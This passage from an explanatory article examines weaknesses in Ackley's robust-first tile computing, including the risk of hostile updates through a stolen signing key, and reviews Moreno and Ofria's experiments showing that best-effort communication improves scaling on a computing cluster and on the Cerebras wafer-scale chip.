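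It also makes every connected tile vulnerable to the same mistakes. Random event order may make an attack less predictable, but a flaw in one element will be present throughout the machine. Ackley and Forrest tried to avoid this uniformity in their work on software diversity. In ccr, an earlier peer-to-peer social network that Ackley worked on, each user was the "god" of their own world and a "mere mortal" in everyone else's, and users could write their own laws of physics. The tiles instead share the same laws so that an atom can behave the same way on both sides of a border.

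The update path is a further weakness, because conventional cryptography relies on deterministic execution, which Ackley doesn't want to depend on. A random error during a signature check will usually make a tile reject a valid update, which does little harm, but an error in the final decision could make it accept a bad one. The same-laws rule would probably isolate that tile from its neighbours, as long as it reports its new laws correctly. A stolen signing key would be much worse, since every tile that trusts the key could accept the same hostile update. Robust elements could not prevent this, because the update would replace them.

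Ackley eventually intends to burn the laws into hardware, which would close this path but also make mistakes very hard to repair. The C214 test doesn't settle these questions either, because Ackley described its environment as "not literally malicious". An adversary would study the membrane and change tactics when an attack failed.

### Best-effort communication on conventional computers

Researchers outside Ackley's group have tested a narrower part of his case, that large machines work better when their parts don't wait for one another. Moreno and Ofria (2022), in *Best-Effort Communication Improves Performance and Scales Robustly on Conventional Hardware*, ran two programs on a university computing cluster. In the synchronised version, all processes waited for one another after every update. In the best-effort version, each process carried on with whatever messages had arrived, and the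 software could drop a message if the outgoing buffer was full.

One program, DISHTINY, simulates the evolution of groups of digital cells, with 3,600 cells per process. The other tries to colour a grid of 2,048 points per process with three colours so that no two neighbours match. A point that matches a neighbour picks again at random, with the odds shifted away from colours that caused conflicts before. The researchers ran up to 64 processes, each on a separate computer, and increased the total size of the problem in step with the number of processes. The fuller analysis by Moreno and colleagues, from August 2026, gives these results for the increase from one process to 64:

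| Measure | Best-effort | Synchronised |
|---|---|---|
| DISHTINY: speed retained per process | 92% | 47% |
| Colouring: speed retained per process | 64% | 5% |
| Colouring: increase in solution error | 1.3× | 4.5× |

At 64 processes, best-effort communication made DISHTINY 2.1 times as fast and the colouring program 12.5 times as fast. In the 2022 paper, DISHTINY had the same speedup, but the colouring program ran 7.8 times as fast. The two publications share authors, programs and a cluster, so neither independently replicates the other, but the speedups are large in both. These results complicate Ackley's contrast between robustness and efficiency, because on a large machine, waiting for every part can reduce performance more than tolerating some late or missing messages.

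The researchers then used the colouring program to compare 64 processes with 256. Typical message delays and losses hardly changed, but the worst cases became more extreme. They traced the most extreme cases to a single faulty computer, then compared runs of 256 processes with and without it. Some delays involving that computer were orders of magnitude longer, but the median process was unaffected. This supports Ackley's claim that a local fault need not slow down the whole machine.

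Moreno and Ofria also found that best-effort communication can create its own problems. If one process falls behind, it sends fewer messages, so its partner has less to read, speeds up, and sends even more messages to the slower process. The researchers used larger buffers and read many messages at a time to keep this from escalating. They also warned that simulated organisms might evolve to flood their neighbours with messages. An attacker could do the same on purpose, but the experiments did not include one.

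In these tests, ordinary processors ran the programs, and any message that arrived was assumed to be intact. The results therefore support Ackley's case against global synchronisation much more than his claim that software can survive corrupted data or faulty computation. Both test programs also suit the approach unusually well. A colouring program can correct a bad choice later, whereas a payroll program can't ignore a missing payment.

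In their second case study, Moreno and colleagues used hardware closer to Ackley's design. The Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine, a chip made for AI workloads, has 883,350 small processors in a grid. Each has 48 kilobytes of memory and communicates directly only with its neighbours. The researchers simulated evolving populations on the chip and reconstructed their family trees from small inherited markers in sampled genomes.

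From late February 2026, part of one row began to corrupt about 5% of the 32-bit words copied from it, which damaged 0.03% of all the genomes collected. The researchers excluded the bad data and kept using the chip for two more months. The fault occurred only when data was copied off the chip, and parity checks confirmed that the simulation itself was sound. A tile program, by contrast, would have to survive similar errors in the atoms it uses.

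The family trees also showed that many lineages had moved across the chip from bottom to top, because organisms migrated slightly more often in that direction. Such a bias can distort the results even when every processor works. T2 tiles could develop a similar bias if atoms near busy borders get fewer events than atoms in the middle, and a program that repairs occasional damage might not correct it.
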